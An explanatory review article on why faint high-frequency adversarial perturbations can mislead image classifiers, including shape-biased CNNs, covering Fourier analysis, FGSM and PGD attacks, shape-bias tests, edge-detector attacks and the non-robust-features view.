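# High-frequency adversarial perturbations and shape-based image classifiers

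## Spatial frequency, shape bias and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to the picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Many of these perturbations look like faint static. Researchers call them high-frequency because their energy lies mostly in rapid, pixel-scale alternations of brightness or colour. A person comparing the two pictures side by side will often notice no difference. High-frequency perturbations can also mislead classifiers that recognise objects mainly by their shape, which is harder to explain because the perturbations leave the shape unchanged.

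Most of the experiments on this question used convolutional neural networks (CNNs). According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and a different design, the transformer, has since taken over.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, a picture has 150,528 numbers.

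A CNN passes this block through a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each perhaps 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, which makes 75 adjustable weights. The network slides each filter across the picture. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is high wherever the patch of picture resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of results is called an activation map. A rule called ReLU then sets all negative results to zero, and a pooling layer shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. In a small example from Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes for the same course, twelve filters turn a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into twelve maps of the same size. Pooling reduces these to 16 by 16, and a last layer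 combines all the remaining numbers into ten scores, one for each class, the highest of which determines the network's prediction.

Real networks stack many such layers. Filters in the first layer usually match edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The network learns these filters during training, which starts from random weights and measures the network's error with a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Training then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights to reduce the loss.

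The network's scores are a differentiable function of the pixels. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, just as training does with respect to the weights. This gradient shows how the loss would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and the attacks described below use it.

### Splitting a picture into frequencies

Any digital image is a sum of waves that look like soft stripes, each with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. The Fourier transform computes the strength and position of every wave, and the inverse transform adds the waves to recover the original image. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it goes from bright to dark and back across the image, measured in cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible wave alternates between bright and dark at every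 pixel, so the highest frequency is 112 cycles per image. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image or from 56 to 112.

In a photograph of a pale tabby cat on a dark sofa, waves of only a few cycles per image produce the bright mass of the body and the rough outline of the head, back and tail. The stripes on the cat's flank might repeat fifteen or twenty times across the picture's width, which puts them in the middle of the scale. Single hairs are one or two pixels thick, and their frequencies run from about 56 cycles per image up to the limit.

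A low-pass filter keeps an image's low frequencies and weakens its high ones. Applied to a picture of a striped cat on a sofa, a mild filter smooths the fur but leaves the stripes, while a severe one leaves only a pale, cat-shaped smudge. A high-pass filter does the reverse, removing the smudge and leaving a nearly uniform grey with the grain of the fur and thin lines where the cat meets the sofa. Crisp edges like these need both high and low frequencies, so shape and low frequency overlap but are not the same. A line drawing of a cat, for example, is all shape but has plenty of energy at high frequencies.

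Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but networks can also use the higher ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on photographs from which they had removed every frequency outside a chosen range. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes. Networks given only low frequencies still classified more than 30% of the pictures correctly when the pictures looked like globs of colour. With only high frequencies, accuracy could exceed 50% on pictures in which people could see almost nothing.

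People rely on a narrower range of spatial frequencies than networks do to recognise objects. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs, one octave at a time, and had 14 people and 76 networks sort them into 16 classes. Noise impaired people most in a band about one octave wide, at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and had little effect on them outside it. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so some frequencies affect a network's answer but hardly affect a person's.

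A network can also turn high frequencies into low ones when a layer samples its input too coarsely, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between black and white and a layer keeps only every second pixel, the remaining pixels are all black or all white, so the highest frequency in the image becomes a uniform tone. Any layer that shrinks its feature maps can cause aliasing.

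### Adversarial examples, budgets and attacks

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. An adversarial example is a second picture *x′*, very close to *x*, for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *y*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular one.

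The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), defines "very close" as a number, which depends on how distance is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets all 150,528 values change at once, each by at most four grey levels, or about 1.6% of the range. The L2 norm measures the change over the whole image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget therefore allows small changes to many values or large changes to a few. With values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, the same as changing just 37 values from zero to full brightness.

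Finding an adversarial example then becomes a problem of maximisation. With θ for the network's weights, *L* for the loss and δ for the perturbation, the attacker looks for

max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The quickest attempt takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

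*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes it once, keeps only its sign at each pixel value, and shifts each value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about one grey level, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time.

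One step is cheap but crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of *x*. FGSM was always meant to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and several smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version of that idea. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

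*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))),

where α is a small step size and Proj brings the picture back inside the budget. For L-infinity this only means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. For L2 the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and shrinks the whole perturbation when it grows too long.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether a better search could find much worse perturbations by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence comes from small images and old networks, and it cannot rule out a rare, worse point that gradients fail to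 reach. They also used PGD for defence through adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that PGD generates against it throughout training.

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker must know the network's design and weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. If the network has a defence, the attacker should know that too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. This matters because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so ordinary PGD fails while another search succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already withstood adaptive attacks by their inventors.

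Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The figure means little unless both are given. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to raise a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 10.6% to 82.1%. A stronger attack at the same budget could lower that accuracy, so careful evaluations run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

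### Measuring shape bias

One can also measure whether a classifier relies on shape. The usual test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. For 16 everyday classes, they collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. All four networks they planned to test correctly classified every picture. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The analysis leaves out images whose shape and texture come from the same class, since these contain no conflict.

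People and networks both chose among the 16 classes, and the instructions told the people that no answer was right or wrong. Let *n*ₛ be the number of images that a model assigns to the shape class and *n*ₜ the number it assigns to the texture class. Then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

Adults had a shape bias of 0.96. The CNNs, all designs from 2012 to 2015, scored much lower, with VGG-16 at 0.17, ResNet-50 at 0.22, GoogLeNet at 0.31 and AlexNet at 0.43. A standard ResNet-50 classified the image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The test remains the most widely used of its kind, but *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of its images are hard to recognise and that the shape-bias ratio doesn't show how often a model identifies either cue correctly.

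"Shape-based classifier" refers to several kinds of model in this literature. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result reached a shape bias of 0.81. A designer can also train a network on degraded photographs, such as blurred ones, so that it has to rely on coarse form instead of fine texture. Another method uses an edge detector to turn each photograph into something like a line drawing before the network receives it, which removes most of the texture. Adversarially trained networks also count, since adversarial training tends to raise shape bias even though its purpose is robustness.

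These methods push a network towards different frequencies. Blurred training images contain mostly low frequencies, whereas edge maps consist of sharp lines, which contain high ones. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images handled every distortion they tried better than an ordinary network did, except blur. They suspected that it had come to rely on sharp edges.

### The puzzle and four views of it

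A faint, fine-grained perturbation can change a classifier's answer even when the classifier has a high shape bias. A perturbation of four grey levels leaves the outline of a cat intact, so a person who relies on shape still recognises the cat.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why convolutional networks are vulnerable to high-frequency adversarial perturbations. The first is that the fine detail of photographs contains real evidence about the label, in patterns called non-robust features, which people cannot see and a small perturbation can reverse. The second is that convolution itself favours high frequencies, whatever the training pictures contain. The third is that a classifier with many thousands of inputs is vulnerable to many kinds of small change, and the high frequency of the familiar ones is incidental. The fourth is that the networks rely on texture, so a network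 that truly recognised objects by their shape should be protected.

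## How a faint fine-grained pattern changes a shape-based prediction

All four explanations share the same basic mechanism. A perturbation makes a tiny change at every pixel, the network adds these changes up, and the sum can outweigh the evidence for the correct class. The explanations differ on why networks end up with weights that allow this and on whether the high frequencies matter.

### Many small changes add up

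Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the total is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", so that a positive total means "cat":

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

A perturbation δ changes this total by *w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*ₙδₙ. If no value may change by more than ε, an attacker who wants a lower score should reduce every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the products then push the same way, and the score falls by

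ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and that ε is 1/255, which is one grey level. The score can then change by at most 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If "cat" led by 3, the attacker could erase the lead by changing each value by about half a grey level. An ordinary image file can't store half a grey level, but changing just over half of the values by a whole level has the same effect.

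If the attacker chose each sign at random instead, most of the changes would cancel. The typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so the score would move by about 0.015. The chosen pattern moves the score 388 times as far as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount. Moving the score by 3 with random signs would take nearly 200 grey levels per value.

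This is why a network can classify images with ordinary noise well and still fail on adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network on images with random noise, limited to the same maximum change per pixel as their attack, FGSM. The network still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

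An attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a classifier like this, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation exactly, and that perturbation did not look like any part of a 3 or a 7. The perturbation budget was large, but people could still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white.

The example with fixed weights of 0.01 exaggerates the effect of picture size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that designers normally start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√*n*. The largest change is then about ε√*n*, instead of growing in proportion to *n*. For a perturbation of one grey level, the largest change is about 0.22 for a picture of 32 by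 32 pixels and 1.5 for one of 224 by 224, while random signs give a change of about 0.004 at either size. They proved that the square-root growth holds for most standard designs before training, including convolutional ones. In their experiments it persisted after training, but weakened when they penalised steep gradients more strongly.

### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

A deep network built from convolutions, ReLU and max pooling is piecewise linear. As long as a perturbation doesn't switch any ReLU unit on or off, or change which value a pooling layer keeps, the score is an exact linear function of the pixels. The argument above then applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. If the perturbation does cause one of these switches, the gradient changes.

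Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how soon this happens in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. They computed every point at which the gradient changed along the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version. These lines crossed many linear pieces, usually more than lines in random directions did. On average, the gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is false.

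Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient at the original picture predicted the damage from attacks quite well. The two results can largely be reconciled, because an attack works if the loss keeps rising along the way, even at a very uneven rate, and PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. So the linear argument explains why a tiny perturbation can be enough, but it is a poor guide to exactly how far a given picture's score will move.

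A steep slope, rather than linearity itself, makes a network vulnerable to attack, and a nearly linear function can have a gentle slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input.

### Why a fine pattern can be cheap to fake

The argument so far doesn't depend on frequency, because the sum is the same whether the signs form broad patches or vary from pixel to pixel. This is one reason why, on the third view, the fine grain is incidental. The case for high frequencies is based on the contrast of natural photographs.

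*Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes how average contrast in natural images falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency (1/*f*). If, for illustration, a wave of 4 cycles per image has an amplitude of 25 grey levels in a photograph of a cat, a wave of 100 cycles per image would have an amplitude of about 1. The network's gain at a frequency is how much the score changes per grey level of amplitude at that frequency. A wave's contribution to the score is its gain times its amplitude, so the fine wave can change the score as much as the coarse one only if its gain is 25 times as high.

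The attacker benefits from the same gain. One grey level of perturbation at 100 cycles per image moves the score 25 times as far as one grey level at 4 cycles. To reverse the evidence completely, the attacker has to swap the wave's bright and dark stripes. This takes a change of 2 grey levels for the fine wave and 50 for the coarse one, and anyone would notice a change of 50.

The factor of 25 is only a rough guide, because amplitude falls with frequency faster in some pictures than in others. For amplitude that falls as 1/*f*^α, *Nature in motion* gives α between about 0.8 and 1.6, with an average near 1.2. The factor would be 13 at α = 0.8, 48 at α = 1.2 and about 170 at α = 1.6.

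A bigger uncertainty is whether networks give fine waves that much weight in the first place. They have a reason to if fine patterns help to predict the label, as the first view holds. But training also pushes the other way, as Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, showed. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a high gain needs large weights. For a network with a single linear layer, they derived that the penalty multiplies the gain at each frequency by

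τ / (τ + λ),

where τ is the variance of the training pictures at that frequency and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the amplitudes in the example, and taking τ as the amplitude squared, τ is 625 for the coarse wave and 1 for the fine one. A penalty of λ = 1 hardly affects the coarse wave but halves the gain of the fine one, so the attacker's advantage drops from 25 to about 12.5. At λ = 25 there is no advantage left.

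Godfrey and colleagues then measured how sensitive the output of trained CNNs was to waves of each frequency. In VGG networks, a family of plain CNNs, sensitivity generally fell as frequency rose, roughly as the contrast in the training pictures does. Networks trained on pictures without low frequencies were relatively more sensitive to higher ones. However, the researchers' predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. ResNets, which many experiments on adversarial examples use, have such connections.

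Yin and colleagues tested two networks of that type by adding a single wave of fixed L2 size to each picture and counting the errors. The ordinary networks were highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. So the gain argument seems to hold better for some networks than for others.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 against eleven kinds of CNN, seven of them trained to match recordings from the human visual cortex. In every one, the perturbation's power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest. Some of that rise is geometric, because they summed the power over all directions and an image has many more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones. Among frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, noise with equal power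 in every wave would have three quarters of its power in the octave from 56 to 112. A perturbation can therefore be mostly high-frequency even if the network's gain at those frequencies is not unusually high.

### Why recognising shape needs high frequencies

A fine-grained pattern can affect a shape-based classifier even though it does not move an object's outline, because the classifier has to find that outline in the pixels. Where a pale cat meets a dark sofa, for example, the brightness jumps within a pixel or two, and without high frequencies that jump would become a gradual slope.

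The simplest edge filter has just two weights, −1 and 1. It subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right, giving zero on a flat surface and 40 at a jump of 40 grey levels. Like any convolution, it treats each wave separately and multiplies the wave's amplitude by a gain. For a wave that advances by ω radians per pixel, the gain of this filter is

2 sin(ω/2).

When the brightness alternates from pixel to pixel, ω is π and the gain is 2, since the values +1, −1, +1 have differences of −2 and +2. For a wave that repeats every 16 pixels, ω is π/8 and the gain is 0.39. The filter therefore amplifies the finest pattern about five times as much as the broader one, although the filter has nothing to do with texture.

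Suppose the cat's back fades into shadow, so that the brightness rises by 20 grey levels over ten pixels. The filter's response to this soft edge is 2 at each pixel. An alternating perturbation of plus and minus 2 grey levels produces responses of plus and minus 4 across the whole picture, twice as strong as the response to the edge. The faint pattern can therefore hide or imitate the weak parts of an outline. It has little effect on a sharp jump of 100 grey levels, where the response stays between 96 and 104.

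Blurring the picture first, by averaging each pixel with its neighbour, removes a pattern that alternates pixel by pixel, because averaging has a gain of cos(ω/2), which is zero at that frequency. The combined gain of averaging and the edge filter is 2 sin(ω/2) cos(ω/2), or sin ω, which peaks at a period of 4 pixels. The table gives the gain at four periods, for the edge filter alone and after one or two rounds of averaging.

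| Period of the wave | Cycles per 224-pixel image | Edge filter alone | One averaging first | Two averagings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 112 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 56 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 8 pixels | 28 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 16 pixels | 14 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

After two rounds of averaging, the gain peaks at 0.77, at a period of about 5 pixels (44 cycles per image). An attacker who knows about the blur can use that frequency. The blur makes the attack harder, because the same false edge now needs about 2.6 times the amplitude and the coarser pattern is easier to see. But blurring enough to remove the peak would also remove the real edges.

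The filters in a real first layer are two-dimensional and have learned weights, so their exact gains differ from these. Still, any filter that responds to sharp contours but not to flat surfaces must have a higher gain at some higher frequency than at the lowest ones.

### From false edges to a wrong class

Small perturbations can make an edge detector miss real edges, report false ones and even draw patterns the attacker chooses. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* by attacking HED, a CNN that estimates whether each pixel lies on an edge. Their strongest attack tried to swap edges and non-edges. It reduced HED's score, which penalises both missed and false edges, from 0.775 to 0.445 with a budget of 4 grey levels, and to 0.312 with 16. HED generally kept high-contrast edges, such as the outline of an animal's leg, but lost more ambiguous ones,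 such as the line between a mountain and the sky, as one would expect if small perturbations hide weak edges more easily than strong ones.

Later layers combine edges into parts. For example, a unit might detect the curve of an ear by adding nine edge responses along an arc, subtracting 20 and applying ReLU. On plain fur each response might be 1, so the sum is 9 − 20 = −11 and the unit outputs zero. If a perturbation adds 4 to each response, the unit outputs 45 − 20 = 25, and the network has detected part of an ear on plain fur. A later layer may combine this false ear part with a false eye, and the last layer adds the result to the score of the wrong class.

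The attacker doesn't need to know that such a unit exists, because the gradient passes back through all the layers to the pixels and so already combines the effects of every edge, part and class score. For the same reason, the perturbation's small light and dark changes are placed where they produce the false edges needed to change the prediction, rather than in a uniform checkerboard.

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an expert traced such a chain in a panda image that a network had misclassified as a monkey, starting from the feature map that contributed most to the wrong answer and working back through the layers. The perturbation had first led the network to detect a monkey's eye, and then a monkey's face in the same region. This is one person's reading of the feature maps for one image, but it fits the mechanism closely.

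Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared activations in the middle layers of a ResNet-50 on clean and attacked pictures. On a clean picture of a digital clock, the strong activations were mostly on meaningful parts. On the attacked version, they also spread over irrelevant areas, and the network classified the clock as a space heater. Xie and colleagues described the perturbation as growing from layer to layer until the false activations overwhelm the real ones, though they acknowledged that this noise is hard to measure. *First line of defense* (2024) shows feature maps that are already visibly noisy after the first layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. Both comparisons allowed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, which is a large limit.

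*Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports that the size of the change stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped only in the final, fully connected layer, which complicates the idea of steady growth. In the convolutional layers, the perturbation changed the direction of the features, meaning their strengths relative to one another. Replacing some panda features with monkey features would have this effect, because it changes the mixture but leaves the total amount of activity much the same.

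Cosgrove and Yuille also showed that an attack on edges alone can change the predicted class. They computed perturbations that made the edge detector HED detect edges everywhere, without using any classifier's gradient, then tested ImageNet classifiers on the altered pictures. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 14.3% for VGG16 and from 78.0% to 43.7% for ResNet-152. The effect depended on the arrangement of the pattern. VGG16's accuracy was 15.9% under a close variant of the attack, but 65.1% when they shuffled the perturbation's pixels. The VGG16 result is partly due to HED having started from VGG16's weights, so the ResNet-152 result is better evidence.

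A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and the repainted ones that raise shape bias was 74.1% accurate without the edge attack and between 41.0% and 51.8% accurate under three versions of it. An ordinary ResNet-50 did worse under two of them and better under the third. A stronger preference for shape changed which false edges reduced accuracy the most, but gave no general protection.

A classifier that receives only edges can fail even more completely. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used HED to turn 500 photographs into edge maps, and a classifier classified the objects from the maps alone. Its accuracy was 79.3% on clean photographs. Attacks on the whole system with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 5.2% with FGSM and 0.3% with five steps of PGD. These attacks could affect the classifier only by changing the edge maps, since it never received the original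 texture.

The same attacked photographs did much less harm to a classifier that used the Canny detector, an older, hand-designed method of finding edges. Its accuracy fell from 76.7% to about 54%. But the attacker had targeted HED, so this is weak evidence of how the Canny version would do against an attack designed for it.

Some experiments suggest that CNNs recognise shape mainly from short pieces of contour. A network that does this is especially vulnerable to false edges, whereas a person who sees a whole cat can ignore a doubtful part of its outline.

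### Why people miss the pattern

People see some spatial frequencies better than others. Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a pattern can be before it becomes invisible. Vision scientists express spatial frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field because the size of a pattern on the retina depends on viewing distance. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics…* that sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. At higher frequencies, the optics of the eye limit sensitivity.

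On a typical modern monitor, one degree of visual angle covers about 60 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide spans 3.7 degrees. At that size, human contrast sensitivity peaks at about 7 to 15 cycles per image. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has 30 cycles per degree, which is three octaves above the top of that range and one octave below the limit of about 60, where even strong stripes disappear. A pattern that varies by one grey level up and down around a medium grey is also very weak, with a contrast of less than 1% in pixel values.

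A faint pattern is also harder to see on top of another pattern than on a plain surface, an effect called contrast masking, so fur in a photograph hides a perturbation better than a bare wall does. Enlarging the picture makes the perturbation easier to see. At eight times the size, pixel-by-pixel alternation falls to just under 4 cycles per degree, within the range where human vision is most sensitive, and a large enough perturbation shows up as coloured speckle.

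Cai and colleagues gave 45 image models, including newer ones such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, pairs of pictures, one plain grey and one with a faint striped patch. They then measured how much each model's internal features differed between the two pictures. None of the models followed the human sensitivity curve, although a few, including DINOv2, were, like humans, most sensitive at middle frequencies.

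People aren't fooled partly because the perturbation is hard to see, but they still recognise the cat when a budget of 16 grey levels makes it plainly visible. Subramanian and colleagues found that people rely on a fairly narrow band of middle frequencies to recognise objects, so they can see grain outside that band without using it to decide what the object is.

### Why shape bias does not measure the worst case

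A shape-bias score is measured on a fixed set of unperturbed cue-conflict images, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst image an attacker can find within the perturbation budget around each original. Two networks can make the same choices on every cue-conflict image even if one network's output changes much more steeply between those images.

A last invented example makes the difference concrete. Two networks decide between "cat" and "elephant" with the same rule,

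*D* = 5*s* + *t*,

and answer "cat" when *D* is positive. Here *s* is 1 for the outline of a cat and −1 for that of an elephant, and *t* does the same for texture. A cat with elephant skin gives 5 − 1 = 4, so both networks answer "cat". An elephant with cat fur gives −4, so both answer "elephant". Each has a perfect shape bias of 1.0.

The networks differ only in how they compute *s* from the pixels. The first uses fine contours with a high gain, so one grey level of perturbation can move *s* by up to 5.9. The second uses the broad light and dark areas of the body with a gain 25 times lower, so one grey level moves *s* by at most 0.24. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, *D* is 6, and an attacker who leaves the texture alone must lower *s* by a little more than 1.2. This takes a perturbation of about 0.2 grey levels per value in the first network and about 5 in the second. With a budget of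 one grey level, an attacker could therefore make the first network misclassify every picture, while the second would still classify them all correctly.

The shape-bias test shows whether shape or texture determines the prediction when the network measures both correctly. An attacker's faint pattern corrupts the measurement of shape, so the network's internal value for shape changes from "cat" to "elephant" even though the cat's outline is still in the picture.

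Shao and colleagues found a similar result in real networks. They steered CNNs towards low frequencies by scrambling the higher ones in some training pictures. This greatly changed which frequencies the networks relied on, but made them only modestly more robust.

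## The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see

Ordinary training rewards a network only for giving the correct label. If the fine grain of cat photographs differs slightly but consistently from that of dog photographs, a network that uses the difference will make fewer mistakes, even if no person can see it. An attacker can then replace one kind of grain with the other. The animal looks the same, but much of the evidence the network uses now points to the wrong class.

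This view attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data and the goal of training, not to a defect in the network. Yin and colleagues' networks could classify more than half of ImageNet's pictures from high frequencies alone, so images do contain useful patterns that people cannot see. But an ordinary network also receives the low frequencies and might ignore the high ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the strongest case that ordinary networks do use such patterns and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing them.

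### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. A feature is robustly useful if it remains informative after an attacker has changed every picture in the worst way the budget allows:

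E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class more strongly than to the right one. The definition doesn't mention frequency, texture or human vision. It does depend on the budget, so a feature can be robust against one grey level and non-robust against eight.

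Ilyas and colleagues examined why training would favour fragile features by analysing a simple case in which the pictures of each class follow a bell curve around an average picture. If a pattern has an average strength of μ in one class and −μ in the other, with variance σ², the best linear classifier gives it a weight proportional to μ/σ². A faint pattern can therefore get a large weight if its strength varies little within each class.

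A broad pattern with μ = 10 and σ = 10 grey levels is as informative as a faint one with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. Either one alone gives the right answer for 84% of pictures, and the two together give it for 92%. But a classifier that uses both gives the broad pattern a weight of 0.1 and the faint one a weight of 2. If an attacker can shift each pattern by one grey level, the accuracy of this classifier drops from 92% to 47%, while the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the broad pattern drops from 84% to 82%. Ordinary training produces the classifier that uses both, because it makes fewer mistakes on unperturbed pictures.

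Adversarial training changes which patterns a classifier relies on. Ilyas and colleagues proved, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, that adversarial training produces a classifier that treats every pattern as more variable than it is. This reduces the weight on faint but consistent patterns the most.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that are useful on ordinary pictures. It has four steps:

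1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and use PGD to perturb the picture until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the picture's correct label with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "frog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed pictures with their correct labels.

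The perturbations for CIFAR-10 had an L2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a picture. Ilyas and colleagues also used a collection of ImageNet animals in nine groups, with a budget of 3. They chose the target classes either at random or by giving every class the label of the next one. The table shows the accuracy of the new networks on ordinary test pictures.

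| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would score 10%. In the animal collection, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so a network could score well by recognising little else.

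The shifted labels make the hardest test. Every visible dog in that training set is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from what people can see would label test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which matched the visible content in training, only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones. So the hidden patterns came from the ordinary network's perturbations, and the new network relied on them more than on the visible animal.

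In a second experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they took another random picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations to the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new picture should contain only the features that the robust network uses. A standard network trained on these pictures without adversarial training was 85.4% accurate on unperturbed test pictures and 21.9% accurate under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. The same training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 0.0%.

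Changing only the training data therefore made a network somewhat robust, but much less so than adversarial training, which reached 70.9% accuracy under the same attack. Either the procedure left many non-robust features in the data, or those features are only part of the cause of the network's vulnerability.

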